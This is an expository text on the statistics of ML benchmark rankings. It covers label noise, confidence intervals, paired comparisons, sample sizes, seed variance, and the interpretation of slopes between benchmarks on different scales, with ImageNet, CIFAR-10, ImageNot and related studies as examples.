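Many wrong labels don't affect the ranking because they lower every model's accuracy equally. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. According to the labels of Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these images are mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. These mislabelled images account for roughly a fifth of all the wrong labels, and none of them affects the ranking of the 66 classifiers. Guo also tested 103 models on images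 from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. About 32% of the benchmark's ImageNet images had no correct label, but the ranking after correction agreed closely with the original (Kendall's tau was 0.93), and the ten best models moved by at most two places.

Wrong labels matter more as models approach the top of a benchmark, because they account for a larger share of the remaining errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand every prediction marked wrong for a few top models. Nearly half were correct, even though the scoring already allowed several labels per image. A half-point lead at that level may have little to do with how well a model recognises objects.

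### More images or more labels per image

With a fixed budget, a test set's creators can collect several labels for each image or one label each for more images. They usually collect several and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label per image gives the best chance of picking the better of two binary classifiers (models that choose between two classes).

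A vote makes each label more accurate, but it also reduces the number of images. Suppose that each worker is right 80% of the time. With single labels, the two-class formula shrinks a true lead to 0.6 of its size. A majority of three workers is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.79, an improvement of about a third. But the same budget buys three times as many images with single labels, and that reduces chance error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. For three labels, the improvement in the lead is

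1 + 2q(1 − q)

where q is the accuracy of a single worker. This is never more than 1.5, so it can't make up for the loss of images. The argument is only a sketch, since it relies on a loose bound. For the full proof, Dorner and Hardt used Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the chance of a rare outcome falls as a sample grows.

The theorem has several conditions:

- There are two classes, and each worker is right more often than wrong on every image.
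- The workers' errors on an image are independent of each other.
- Labels are at least as accurate on images that only the better classifier gets right as on images that only the worse one gets right.
- Differences in difficulty between images don't make voting much less effective on the second of these groups than on the first.
- The budget is large, and unlabelled images cost next to nothing.

Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for budgets of any size, and a search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception. They leave open whether it holds for more than two classes. They recommend collecting several labels per example when the accuracy level matters more than the ranking, and also for a small initial sample, to check whether the workers understand the task.

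The theorem is about how to spend a budget when labels are noisy. A test set with clean labels would still need fewer images. The theorem also doesn't cover systematic errors, and adding images with the same error would only make the result look more certain. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems therefore goes too far when it summarises this work as a proof that noisy labels are "not a problem for reliable benchmarking".

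It doesn't justify collecting ImageNet with a single vote per picture either, because those votes also determined which pictures entered the dataset. The cost condition often fails for medical images. If a hospital has only 500 suitable scans, it can't get more by skipping second opinions.

### Confidence intervals for a single accuracy

A test set is a sample, so a model's measured accuracy differs by chance from its accuracy on all images of the same kind. If the n test images are independent draws, the usual 95% confidence interval is

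a ± 1.96 √[a(1 − a)/n]

where a is the measured accuracy. The formula works poorly for very small test sets and for accuracies close to 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval is a better choice. It also assumes that each image adds new information. Ten frames of the same deer from one camera trap count as ten images but are worth little more than one.

The second column of the table gives this margin for an accuracy of 75%. The other two columns give the margin for one model's lead over another, calculated in two ways.

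| Test images | Margin for one accuracy | Margin for a lead, models treated as independent | Margin for a lead, paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.85 | ±1.2 | ±0.62 |
| 50,000 | ±0.38 | ±0.54 | ±0.28 |
| 100,000 | ±0.27 | ±0.38 | ±0.20 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Results for individual classes are much less certain than the overall score. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, a class accuracy of 75% has a margin of about 12 points.

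### Why paired comparison is sharper

Two models tested on the same images share much of their sampling error. If the sample includes many easy images, both scores go up and the gap between them stays about the same. People who check whether the models' confidence intervals overlap ignore this, so they miss many real differences.

A paired comparison looks only at images that exactly one of the models gets right. If d is the share of such images and g is the lead, the standard error of the lead is

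√[(d − g²)/n]

If models A and B are tested on 10,000 images and exactly one of them is right on 10% of these, B on 550 images and A on 450, then B leads by one point with a standard error of 0.32 points. The lead is more than three times its standard error, which is strong evidence that B is better. Treating the models as independent at 75% accuracy gives the same lead a standard error of 0.61 points. The lead is then only 1.6 times its standard error, which would not usually count as significant.

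Disagreement between models also shows which images need labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) made 108 comparisons on nine datasets. In all of them, labels for the items on which the models disagreed were enough to determine which was more accurate. Someone choosing between two finished models can therefore run both on unlabelled images and label only those on which their answers differ. The makers of a public benchmark can't do this, because they don't know which models people will compare. In the same comparisons, these labels were never enough to settle the choice when the measure also took the models' confidence into account.

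### How label errors raise the number of images needed

The paired formula can also be turned round to plan a test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of g at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

n = 7.85 (d − g²)/g²

images. Because the lead enters as a square, detecting half the lead takes about four times as many. With a disagreement of 10%, a lead of one point takes about 7,800 images and a lead of half a point about 31,000.

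Random label errors increase the number of images needed, and the size of the increase depends strongly on the number of classes. The table gives the number of images needed for a true lead of one point and a true disagreement of 10%.

| Wrong labels | 1,000 classes | 2 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| 10% | 8,700 | 12,300 |
| 30% | 11,200 | 49,000 |

When two models are compared on 1,000 classes, a wrong label usually matches neither model's answer, so the image doesn't affect the comparison. A test set with 30% wrong labels then works like a clean one with 30% fewer images. With two classes, one of the models always matches the label when they disagree, so a wrong label credits the wrong model and cancels out a correct label elsewhere. Noisy labels are therefore a much smaller problem for a dataset like ImageNot than for one that separates harmless skin lesions from melanoma.

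A two-point lead can be meaningful even when 15% of the labels are wrong, because all models are scored against the same wrong labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how fast computer programs run, simulates this effect. With 15% of the labels corrupted at random, the lead of one language model over another had a standard deviation of 0.57 points when all models shared the errors, compared with 1.52 points when each model had its own.

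Comparing more models at once also takes more images, but the number needed grows slowly. Dorner and Hardt show that, if the best model's lead stays the same, the number of rivals a test set can reliably distinguish it from grows exponentially with the number of images. In one of their examples, where the best model leads by ten points and a quarter of the labels are wrong, 1,500 labels guarantee a 95% probability of choosing the best of more than 17 models. Comparing models whose accuracies are much closer takes far more labels.

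### Variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns individual trained networks. Comparing architectures also requires accounting for differences between training runs with different seeds. Using more test images gives a more precise estimate of each network's accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate the same architecture would have been in another run.

If s is the standard deviation of accuracy between runs and each architecture gets r runs, the standard error of the lead is roughly

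√(2s²/r + d/n)

Suppose s is 0.3 points and the disagreement is 10%. With one run of each architecture and 50,000 test images, the standard error is 0.45 points. Ten times as many images would reduce it to 0.43, while five runs of each architecture on the original images would reduce it to 0.24. On a test set as large as ImageNet's, extra training runs are often more useful than extra images, but they are expensive, which may be why so many comparisons of architectures rely on a single run.

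Something similar happens with AI agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the program that connects the model to the software tools it uses to carry out tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agent rankings can be trusted, using the squared correlation between measured and true scores, which lies between 0 and 1. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, this reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on nine benchmarks. For the models themselves, whatever the scaffold, it was between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it by no more than 0.10. A training run plays much the same part in a comparison of architectures as a scaffold does here, so a benchmark can rank trained networks almost perfectly and still be an uncertain guide to their architectures.

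### The highest rank correlation two test sets can show

Chance error also limits how well two rankings can agree. Even if two test sets are random samples from exactly the same collection of images, their rankings will differ somewhat. If V is the variance of the models' true accuracies and E is the variance that chance adds to each score (leaving out the luck that all models share), the expected Pearson correlation between two test sets of equal size is about

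V/(V + E)

For models that disagree on 10% of the images, E is about 0.05/n. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.50 with 2,000 images in each test set, 0.83 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. If the standard deviation is five points, the limit is about 0.99 even with 2,000 images. Rank correlations have similar limits, but Kendall's tau is lower. For normally distributed accuracies, a Pearson correlation of 0.83 corresponds to a tau of about 0.63.

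A low rank correlation among models with similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two datasets favour different models. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should estimate how much agreement sampling noise allows by splitting one test set randomly in half and comparing the rankings on the two halves. These rankings will agree somewhat less than rankings on two full test sets would, because the halves are smaller. If the rankings on the two datasets agree about as well as the rankings on the two halves, sampling noise is enough to explain the disagreement.

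### How many datasets a stable ranking needs

A ranking for a whole field, such as tabular data or ecology, has chance error from the choice of datasets as well as from the images or rows in each. *STRABLE* (2026) tests 445 methods on 108 tables that contain both text and numbers. It splits the tables at random into two sets of 54 and ranks the methods on each. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.86, which means that 7% of the pairs of methods were in a different order. The paper estimates a tau of 0.93 between the ranking from all 108 tables and the ranking that an unlimited supply of such tables would give. A benchmark's ranking is closer to that ideal ranking than to the ranking from another benchmark of the same size, because the other benchmark also has chance error.

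Much smaller collections of datasets can be enough to rank models roughly. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for the smallest group of datasets that would reproduce a full benchmark's ranking with a Spearman's rho of at least 0.90. They chose the datasets in several ways, such as picking ones as unlike each other as possible.

| Field | Datasets in full benchmark | Models | Datasets needed on average | Datasets needed, cautious estimate |
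|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 35 | 5 | 11 |
| Language | 57 | 31 | 5 to 6 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 15 | More than 20 |

The figures are medians over the selection methods that reached the target. The cautious estimate uses the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, so it suits someone who will choose datasets only once. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because the small group of datasets is part of the full benchmark, so the two rankings share some results. For recommender systems, choosing datasets at random preserved the ranking as well as any of the more elaborate methods.

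By this standard, the 12 datasets that Kornblith, Shlens and Le used are a reasonable number for a rough average ranking, while the six application datasets of Fang and colleagues are rather few. The comparison is loose, since nobody has made the same calculation for image datasets. The standard also applies only to the average ranking over many datasets. A researcher who wants to know how models rank on one particular kind of X-ray needs more X-rays of that kind rather than more datasets.

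Varied test data supports a claim about a broad field better than more data of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of a model ranking across different agent tasks would rise from 0.44 to 0.75 if the same number of tasks came from nine benchmarks instead of one. But an average over varied datasets can hide groups of datasets on which the models rank differently. On *STRABLE*, the rankings for tables with the shortest and the longest text entries were almost unrelated (tau was about 0.09). More tables of both kinds would make the average ranking more stable, but it would still be a poor guide for someone whose tables contain mostly long text.

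## Reading the slope between two benchmarks

A rank correlation shows how well models keep their order on a new dataset, but not how much of a lead survives the move. To find that out, researchers plot the models on a graph. Each point is a model, with its accuracy on one dataset on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the other on the vertical axis. They then fit a straight line:

accuracy on dataset 2 = b × accuracy on dataset 1 + c

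The slope b is the average number of points gained on dataset 2 for each point gained on dataset 1. At a slope of 0.5, a ten-point lead shrinks to five. The same accuracies can give a slope above or below 1 depending on the scale of the axes, so the slope is not a direct measure of how well improvements transfer. It also means something different when researchers retrain the models on dataset 2 instead of re-testing them.

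### Slopes for re-tested networks

The rebuilt test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* produced the best-known slopes. The intervals for these slopes come from 100,000 fits to random resamples of the data.

| Original test set | Slope | 95% interval | Intercept, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 1.63 to 1.76 | −72.7 | −78.6 to −67.5 |
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.19 | −20.2 | −26.0 to −17.8 |

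Each point is one trained network, tested with the same weights on both sets of images, so the slope describes the effect of changing the test images. A slope above 1 means the better networks lose less accuracy on the new images. A network that is ten percentage points ahead on the original ImageNet images is about 11 ahead on the new ones, and a ten-point lead on CIFAR-10 grows to about 17. The usual form of overfitting to the test set would have pushed the slopes below 1.

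Accuracy can drop by a large amount even when the slope is above 1. Here, the line predicts 68.6% accuracy on the new images for a network with 80% on the original ImageNet images. The intercept is hard to interpret by itself because it is the predicted score of a network that gets nothing right on the original images, and here it is negative. The predicted score at a typical original accuracy is more useful.

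The line is also unreliable outside the accuracy range of the networks it was fitted to. One method from before deep learning scored 21.2% on the original ImageNet images and 15.0% on the new ones, where the line predicts about 3%.

The slope on ImageNet may exceed 1 partly because of how the researchers matched the new images to the old. When Engstrom and colleagues corrected for noisy votes, weak and strong networks lost about the same amount of accuracy on the new images, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.

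### How the scale changes the slope

On CIFAR-10, the best network went from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older method based on random features went from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best network lost far fewer points, 2.9 against 12.5. But its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, which is 2.8 times as high, while the older method's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, or 1.9 times as high. (For the weakest of the 34 models, the factor was also 1.9.)

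Both comparisons are correct, and they matter to different people. On the new images, the best network makes 29 more mistakes per 1,000 and the older method makes 125 more, so the best network loses less accuracy. But someone who can barely tolerate an error rate of 1.6% has more reason to worry that the best network's error rate rises by a factor of 2.8.

Statisticians often stretch accuracies before fitting a line, because a given number of points means more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Two common scales are

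probit(a) = Φ⁻¹(a)

logit(a) = ln[a/(1 − a)]

where a is the accuracy as a fraction and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. On the probit scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal factors.

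The next table compares one weak and one strong model from each experiment on the different scales. For ImageNet, these are AlexNet and PNASNet, the network with the highest original accuracy. Each slope comes from only two models, so it differs a little from the fitted slope.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, old and new images | 85.6%, 73.1% | 56.5%, 44.0% |
| Stronger model, old and new images | 98.4%, 95.5% | 82.9%, 72.2% |
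| Slope in points | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Slope on the probit scale | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Slope on the logit scale | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Growth in the weaker model's errors | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Growth in the stronger model's errors | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

Measured in percentage points, the stronger model's lead grows on both datasets. On the probit scale, it stays the same on CIFAR-10 and shrinks slightly on ImageNet, and on the logit scale it shrinks on both. Recht and colleagues take their slopes as evidence that models become more robust as they become more accurate, which is true in percentage points but not on the probit or logit scale.

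A straight line fits better over a wide range of accuracies on the probit scale, which is the argument for using it. In percentage points, the ImageNet slope is 0.82 between the method with 21.2% and AlexNet, and 1.07 between AlexNet and PNASNet, so the relation bends upward. On the probit scale, the two slopes are 0.92 and 0.94. The better fit makes the probit scale convenient for describing the data, but a user who bears a loss for every mistake still needs the difference in percentage points to make a decision.

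### A model of image difficulty

Recht and colleagues show how a straight line on the probit scale could arise. They assume that each image has a difficulty τ, that each network has a skill s, and that the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). They also assume that the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

To get the network's accuracy, one has to average Φ(s − τ) over all the images. By definition, Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal random number Z is below s − τ, or in other words that Z + τ is below s. The sum Z + τ also follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so

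accuracy = Φ[(s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)]

On the probit scale, the accuracy is simply (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1). Writing this down for two test sets and eliminating s gives

probit accuracy on set 2 = u × probit accuracy on set 1 + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

The slope u depends only on how much image difficulty varies within each test set. It is 1 if difficulty varies equally in both sets and below 1 if it varies more in the second, because a model's skill then matters less relative to which image it is given. The intercept v is negative if the second set is harder on average.

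For CIFAR-10, the two models in the table give u = 1.00 and v = −0.44. Under this model, the new images are harder than the old ones but vary in difficulty by the same amount. The slope in points is steep only because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which reduces the differences between good networks more on the easier test set than on the harder one. The slope should therefore increase with accuracy. A shift of −0.44 predicts a slope in points of about 1.5 near 86% and 2.2 near 98%. The published results fit this well, with a slope of 1.5 between models with original accuracies of 85.6% and 88.5%, and 2.3 between models with 95.9% and 98.4%.

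For ImageNet, u is 0.94 and v is −0.31, so the new images are harder and vary slightly more in difficulty. If the standard deviation of difficulty were 1 for the original images, it would be about 1.12 for the new ones.

Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Its main limitation for questions about rankings is that it assumes each image has the same difficulty for every network. The more skilled network is then better on any set of images, so the ranking can change only by chance. In reality, one network may be better with drawings and another with blurred pictures, and such differences could reverse a ranking.

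### Why similar mistakes produce a straight line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the lines without assuming bell curves. Their explanation relies on the fact that image classifiers make similar mistakes.

Suppose model B gets right every image that model A does, plus some more, and model C gets right every image that B does, plus some more. B's lead over A is the share of images that B and C get right and A gets wrong, and C's lead over B is the share that only C gets right. If both kinds of image are 10% more common in a new test set, both leads grow by 10%, and the three models lie on a line with a slope of 1.1. If one share grows by a much larger percentage than the other, the models no longer lie on a straight line.

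In this account, the slope shows how the share of images that only some of the models get right changes from one benchmark to the other. Images that all the models get right, or all get wrong, shift every model's accuracy by the same amount and do not affect the slope.

Real models come fairly close to this perfect ordering. Mania and Sra compared pairs of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested, measuring the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger gets wrong. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made mistakes independently, the share would be 18%.

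The second condition is that the two test sets are sufficiently alike. For any three models, Mania and Sra look at each pattern of right and wrong answers, such as "A wrong, B and C right". If p is the pattern's share of the original images and q is its share of the new ones, they require

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

For ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, all 274,560 patterns satisfy this with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. A pattern's share therefore falls by at most 31% or rises by at most 38%, with an additional allowance of less than one percentage point in either direction. The two sets may still differ greatly in ways that don't affect these patterns.

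Neither perfectly ordered models nor similar test sets are enough alone. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, three perfectly ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the first test set and 50%, 90% and 90% on the second, because the images that separate the first two models are four times as common in the second set. In the other example, the test sets are as similar as the two ImageNet sets, but the models make independent mistakes. Their accuracies go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the first two models change order.

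Mania and Sra also compared ways of fitting the accuracies of 66 ImageNet models. A straight line had an R² of 0.988 on raw accuracies and 0.998 on the probit scale, but two joined straight pieces on raw accuracies reached 0.997. A good probit fit is therefore weak evidence that image difficulties follow a bell curve.

The explanation does not account for why the models make such similar mistakes. They may do so because they learned from the same training images or because their designs are alike. Shared training images would help explain why CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web pictures, lies above the line fitted to the ImageNet-trained models on the rebuilt test set. Researchers call the distance above such a line effective robustness. Fitting one line to models with very different training data can hide this distance or produce a slope that describes neither group.

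### Where the lines hold for re-tested models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They tested the models on many pairs of datasets, training them only on the first dataset in each pair. The table gives R² for a straight-line fit on the probit scale.

| First dataset | Second dataset | R² |
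|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
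| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with ordinary random noise | 0.44 |

The linear trends also hold for datasets other than rebuilt test sets, including satellite images, but they can fail after a small change to the images. The correlation was also weak for breast tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that got 95% right on samples from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on the new ones. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation. One possible reason is that many samples come from the same slides, which makes the test set effectively smaller than its number of samples.

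Where the CIFAR-10 line held, Miller and colleagues found that longer training, other hyperparameters or more training images moved a model along it. Even models trained on 1% of the images lay on the same line. So if network B is ahead of network A on both test sets, the line does not show whether B has the better architecture or its developers trained it longer or on more images.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned lay on the same line as networks trained from scratch for satellite images, but on a different line for camera traps. Miller and colleagues suggest that networks may learn from ImageNet to cope with unfamiliar viewpoints, which helps with new camera positions but not with satellite images, because those are always taken from above.

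They also prove that a line must appear in a simple case. Suppose that there are two classes, and that the images of each class form a round cloud of points with centre μ or −μ and spread σ. For a linear classifier with direction θ, the probit accuracy is θ·μ/(σ|θ|). In the new dataset, the centres are α times as far out, with an additional shift β in a random direction, and the spread is γ times as large. Then

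new probit accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × old probit accuracy

The random shift has little effect when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to θ. The slope α/γ is below 1 if the classes have moved closer together relative to their spread.

The proof no longer holds if the clouds change shape. Adding equal noise in all directions changes their shape when the images' natural variation is unequal across directions. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, consistent with the theory.

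A probit slope of 0.94 has at least two possible explanations. The new images may vary more in difficulty, or the classes may be harder to separate. We cannot tell which is right from the slope alone, so we also need evidence from the images.

### When the relation is curved

A straight line can also be the wrong shape for the relationship between two benchmarks. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied test sets that mix a majority and a minority group of images in different proportions. In one example, most cats in the training images are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. A network can then do well by recognising the background, which helps on the majority but hurts on the minority, the outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Researchers call such a link between class and background a spurious correlation.

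For each of several datasets, Liang and colleagues trained 500 models and plotted accuracy on the minority against accuracy on the majority. The points formed a narrow curve, which they call a "moon shape". Switching to the probit scale straightened the curve when the minority was merely rare, but not when the training data contained a spurious correlation.

An experiment tested whether the spurious correlation caused the curve by varying the correlation's strength in a set of 10,000 small pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars. The task was to distinguish things that fly from things that stay on the ground, and the misleading clue was whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. The number of pictures in each class stayed the same, as did the numbers of animals and vehicles. The curve became more pronounced as the clue became more strongly linked to the class.

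On part of some curves, the models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. An overall slope can hide this. In the main experiments, the majority made up 90% of the first test set and 50% of the second. If k is the change in minority accuracy for each point gained on the majority, then

slope between the two test sets = (0.5 + 0.5k)/(0.9 + 0.1k)

With k = −0.5, the minority loses half a point for every point the majority gains, but the slope is still positive, at 0.29. The model that does better on the first test set also does better on the second, even though it does worse on the minority. This loss is visible only when each group is plotted separately.

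Predictions are also unreliable when the relationship between accuracies is curved. Some researchers estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled pictures from how often pairs of models agree, assuming that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. Liang and colleagues found that this method overestimates accuracy when there are spurious correlations, because the models then agree on wrong answers.

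### Fitting many benchmarks at once

The same idea extends to more than two benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, placed 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

logit of the score = α(C − D)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most, so α is high. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, scores rise slowly with capability and α is low.

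Eliminating C from the equations for two benchmarks gives a straight line on the logit scale:

logit of score 2 = (α₂/α₁) × logit of score 1 + α₂(D₁ − D₂)

The slope between two benchmarks is the ratio of their individual slopes. Suppose two benchmarks are equally difficult, but the second has twice the slope of the first. When a model improves from 50% to 73% on the first, it improves from 50% to 88% on the second. The benchmarks differ only in how their tasks are spread, so the larger gain is not evidence about the model. This matches the Gaussian difficulty model, in which less variation in the second test set also makes the slope steeper.

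Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores because most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. The common scale makes it possible to compare models with no benchmark in common, but only as far as one number can describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predicted and actual scores had an average R² of 0.81, so models may still differ in ways the scale doesn't capture. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Part of the scatter in a plot of these two benchmarks would therefore come from what each company optimises for.

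The formula also assumes that scores range from 0% to 100%. A model that guesses on questions with four options gets 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Near these limits the logit line bends, so the fitted slope depends on how many very weak or very strong models are included.

### Slopes between retrained networks

In ImageNot, each point represents two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet's classes and the other on ImageNot's. The first network's result gives the horizontal position, and the second's gives the vertical position. Salaudeen and Hardt report a slope of 0.46 in the first version of their study and 1.01 in the second. These slopes do not contradict each other, because they are on different scales and come from different experiments.

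The first slope uses raw accuracies. For the second, Salaudeen and Hardt divided every accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset, which is 0.57 on ImageNet and about 0.40 on ImageNot. Dividing the horizontal values by 0.57 and the vertical ones by 0.40 changes the slope to

ratio slope = raw slope × 0.57/0.40

A ratio slope of 1.01 therefore corresponds to a slope of about 0.71 in points. The most accurate network leads the least accurate by 28 points on ImageNet and 20 on ImageNot, which also gives a ratio of about 0.71.

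The remaining difference between 0.46 and 0.71 is real. The second version adds three architectures, including a vision transformer. Instead of trying the same four learning rates for every network, Salaudeen and Hardt also started each one from the settings its developers had used on ImageNet. For the newest networks, those settings include training methods that the first version left out. This change could have widened the newest networks' lead on ImageNot and made the line steeper, but Salaudeen and Hardt did not test that.

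The same two networks, AlexNet and EfficientNet V2-L, give four different slopes:

| Scale | Slope from ImageNet to ImageNot | What a slope of 1 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy divided by AlexNet's | 1.02 | The ratio between the accuracies is the same |
| Percentage points | 0.71 | The lead in points is the same |
| Probit | 0.59 | The lead is the same in probit units |
| Logit | 0.56 | The odds of a right answer grow by the same factor |

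EfficientNet V2-L's odds of being right are 4.3 times AlexNet's on ImageNet but 2.3 times on ImageNot. The share of AlexNet's errors that it removes also falls by about half, from 65% to 33%. The improvement carries over in full only when it is measured as the ratio of the two models' accuracies. On the other scales, about half of it carries over.

A ratio slope of 1 means that ImageNot accuracy is roughly a fixed fraction of ImageNet accuracy, here about 0.7. Random errors in the test labels would cause this proportional drop, but so could harder classes or weaker training. The ratio slope also depends heavily on a single network. If the divisor for ImageNot were 42% instead of 40%, the slope would fall from 1.01 to 0.96 without any change in how the architectures compare.

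Salaudeen and Hardt warn against reading their slopes like those of Recht and colleagues, because they trained separate networks on ImageNet and ImageNot, which differ in task, difficulty and data. When the same network is tested on old and new images, a point on the diagonal means that it does equally well on both, and a point below the diagonal means that it does worse on the new ones. The diagonal doesn't have this meaning for retrained networks. EfficientNet V2-L scored 25 points lower on ImageNot than on ImageNet, but the two scores come from different networks, so the difference isn't a loss of accuracy by either one. A slope below 1 also wouldn't be evidence that the architectures had overfit to ImageNet, because a harder task or noisier training labels could flatten the line too.

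The same caution applies to fine-tuned networks, such as those on Fang and colleagues' application datasets, where the slopes ranged from 0.00 to 0.29. Some of those datasets use a metric other than accuracy, so slopes for different datasets are not directly comparable.

Similar slopes can also come with different correlations. When Salaudeen and Hardt fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10, the slope was 0.29 for those pretrained on ImageNet and 0.26 for those pretrained on ImageNot, but the correlations were 0.95 and 0.83. The average gain in CIFAR-10 accuracy was nearly the same, but the ImageNot networks were more scattered around the line. Both slopes are low, probably because accuracies on CIFAR-10 are close to the maximum.

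### What happens with a narrow range of models

The range of the models affects the correlation even if nothing else changes. Let sx be the standard deviation of their accuracies on the first dataset, b the slope and s the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. The accuracies on the second dataset have variance b²·sx² + s², of which the line accounts for b²·sx². The correlation is therefore

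r = b·sx/√(b²·sx² + s²)

The table gives r for a slope of 1 and a scatter of one point.

| Standard deviation of the models' accuracies | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.99 |
| 3 points | 0.95 |
| 1 point | 0.71 |
| 0.5 points | 0.45 |

The relation between the datasets is the same in every row. A high correlation among models from AlexNet to the newest designs can therefore leave much uncertainty about which of two similar models will score higher. If the nine ImageNot architectures have a standard deviation of about 8 points on ImageNet, a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 0.71 imply a scatter of about 0.8 points around the regression line on ImageNot. A model that leads by one point on ImageNet would then be expected to lead by 0.7 points on ImageNot, and the scatter could easily reverse that lead.

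The reverse mistake is to take a low correlation among similar models as a failure to transfer. The eight models in places 43 to 50 of Recht and colleagues' ImageNet ranking have original accuracies within a point of each other. Among them, the correlation with accuracy on the new images is only 0.08, and the fitted slope is 0.11, compared with 1.11 for the full range of models. But the 95% interval for the smaller slope runs from about −1.3 to 1.5, which includes 1.11. With a scatter of 0.6 points, roughly that of the full set of networks, the formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.5. With only eight models, chance could explain the difference between 0.5 and 0.08.

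A narrow range can also make the slope itself too low. Random error in the vertical direction only makes the slope less certain, but random error in the horizontal direction flattens it. If e is the standard deviation of chance error in the accuracies on the first dataset, and sx refers to the models' true accuracies, the expected slope is

b × sx²/(sx² + e²)

An error of half a point barely changes the slope when the models' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, but lowers it by a fifth when the standard deviation is one point. For architectures, the error includes variation between training runs, so averaging several runs helps here too. Because of this error, swapping the axes does not simply turn a slope of b into 1/b.

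### What to report with a slope

A reader can interpret a slope only with some details of how the researchers obtained it:

- whether each point is a network re-tested without further training, a fine-tuned network or an architecture trained separately on each dataset, and how much the training differed
- the score and scale on each axis, with slopes in points and on the probit or logit scale if any accuracies are close to 0% or 100%
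- for accuracies relative to a baseline, the baseline's raw accuracy on both datasets
- a confidence interval for the slope, and the line's value at one or two typical accuracies
- the number of models, the standard deviation of their accuracies, and the scatter around the line in points
- the slope without the weakest models, and a separate slope for models of similar quality if the choice is between such models
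- the plot itself, with different marks for models trained on different data, and separate plots for groups of images that matter to users
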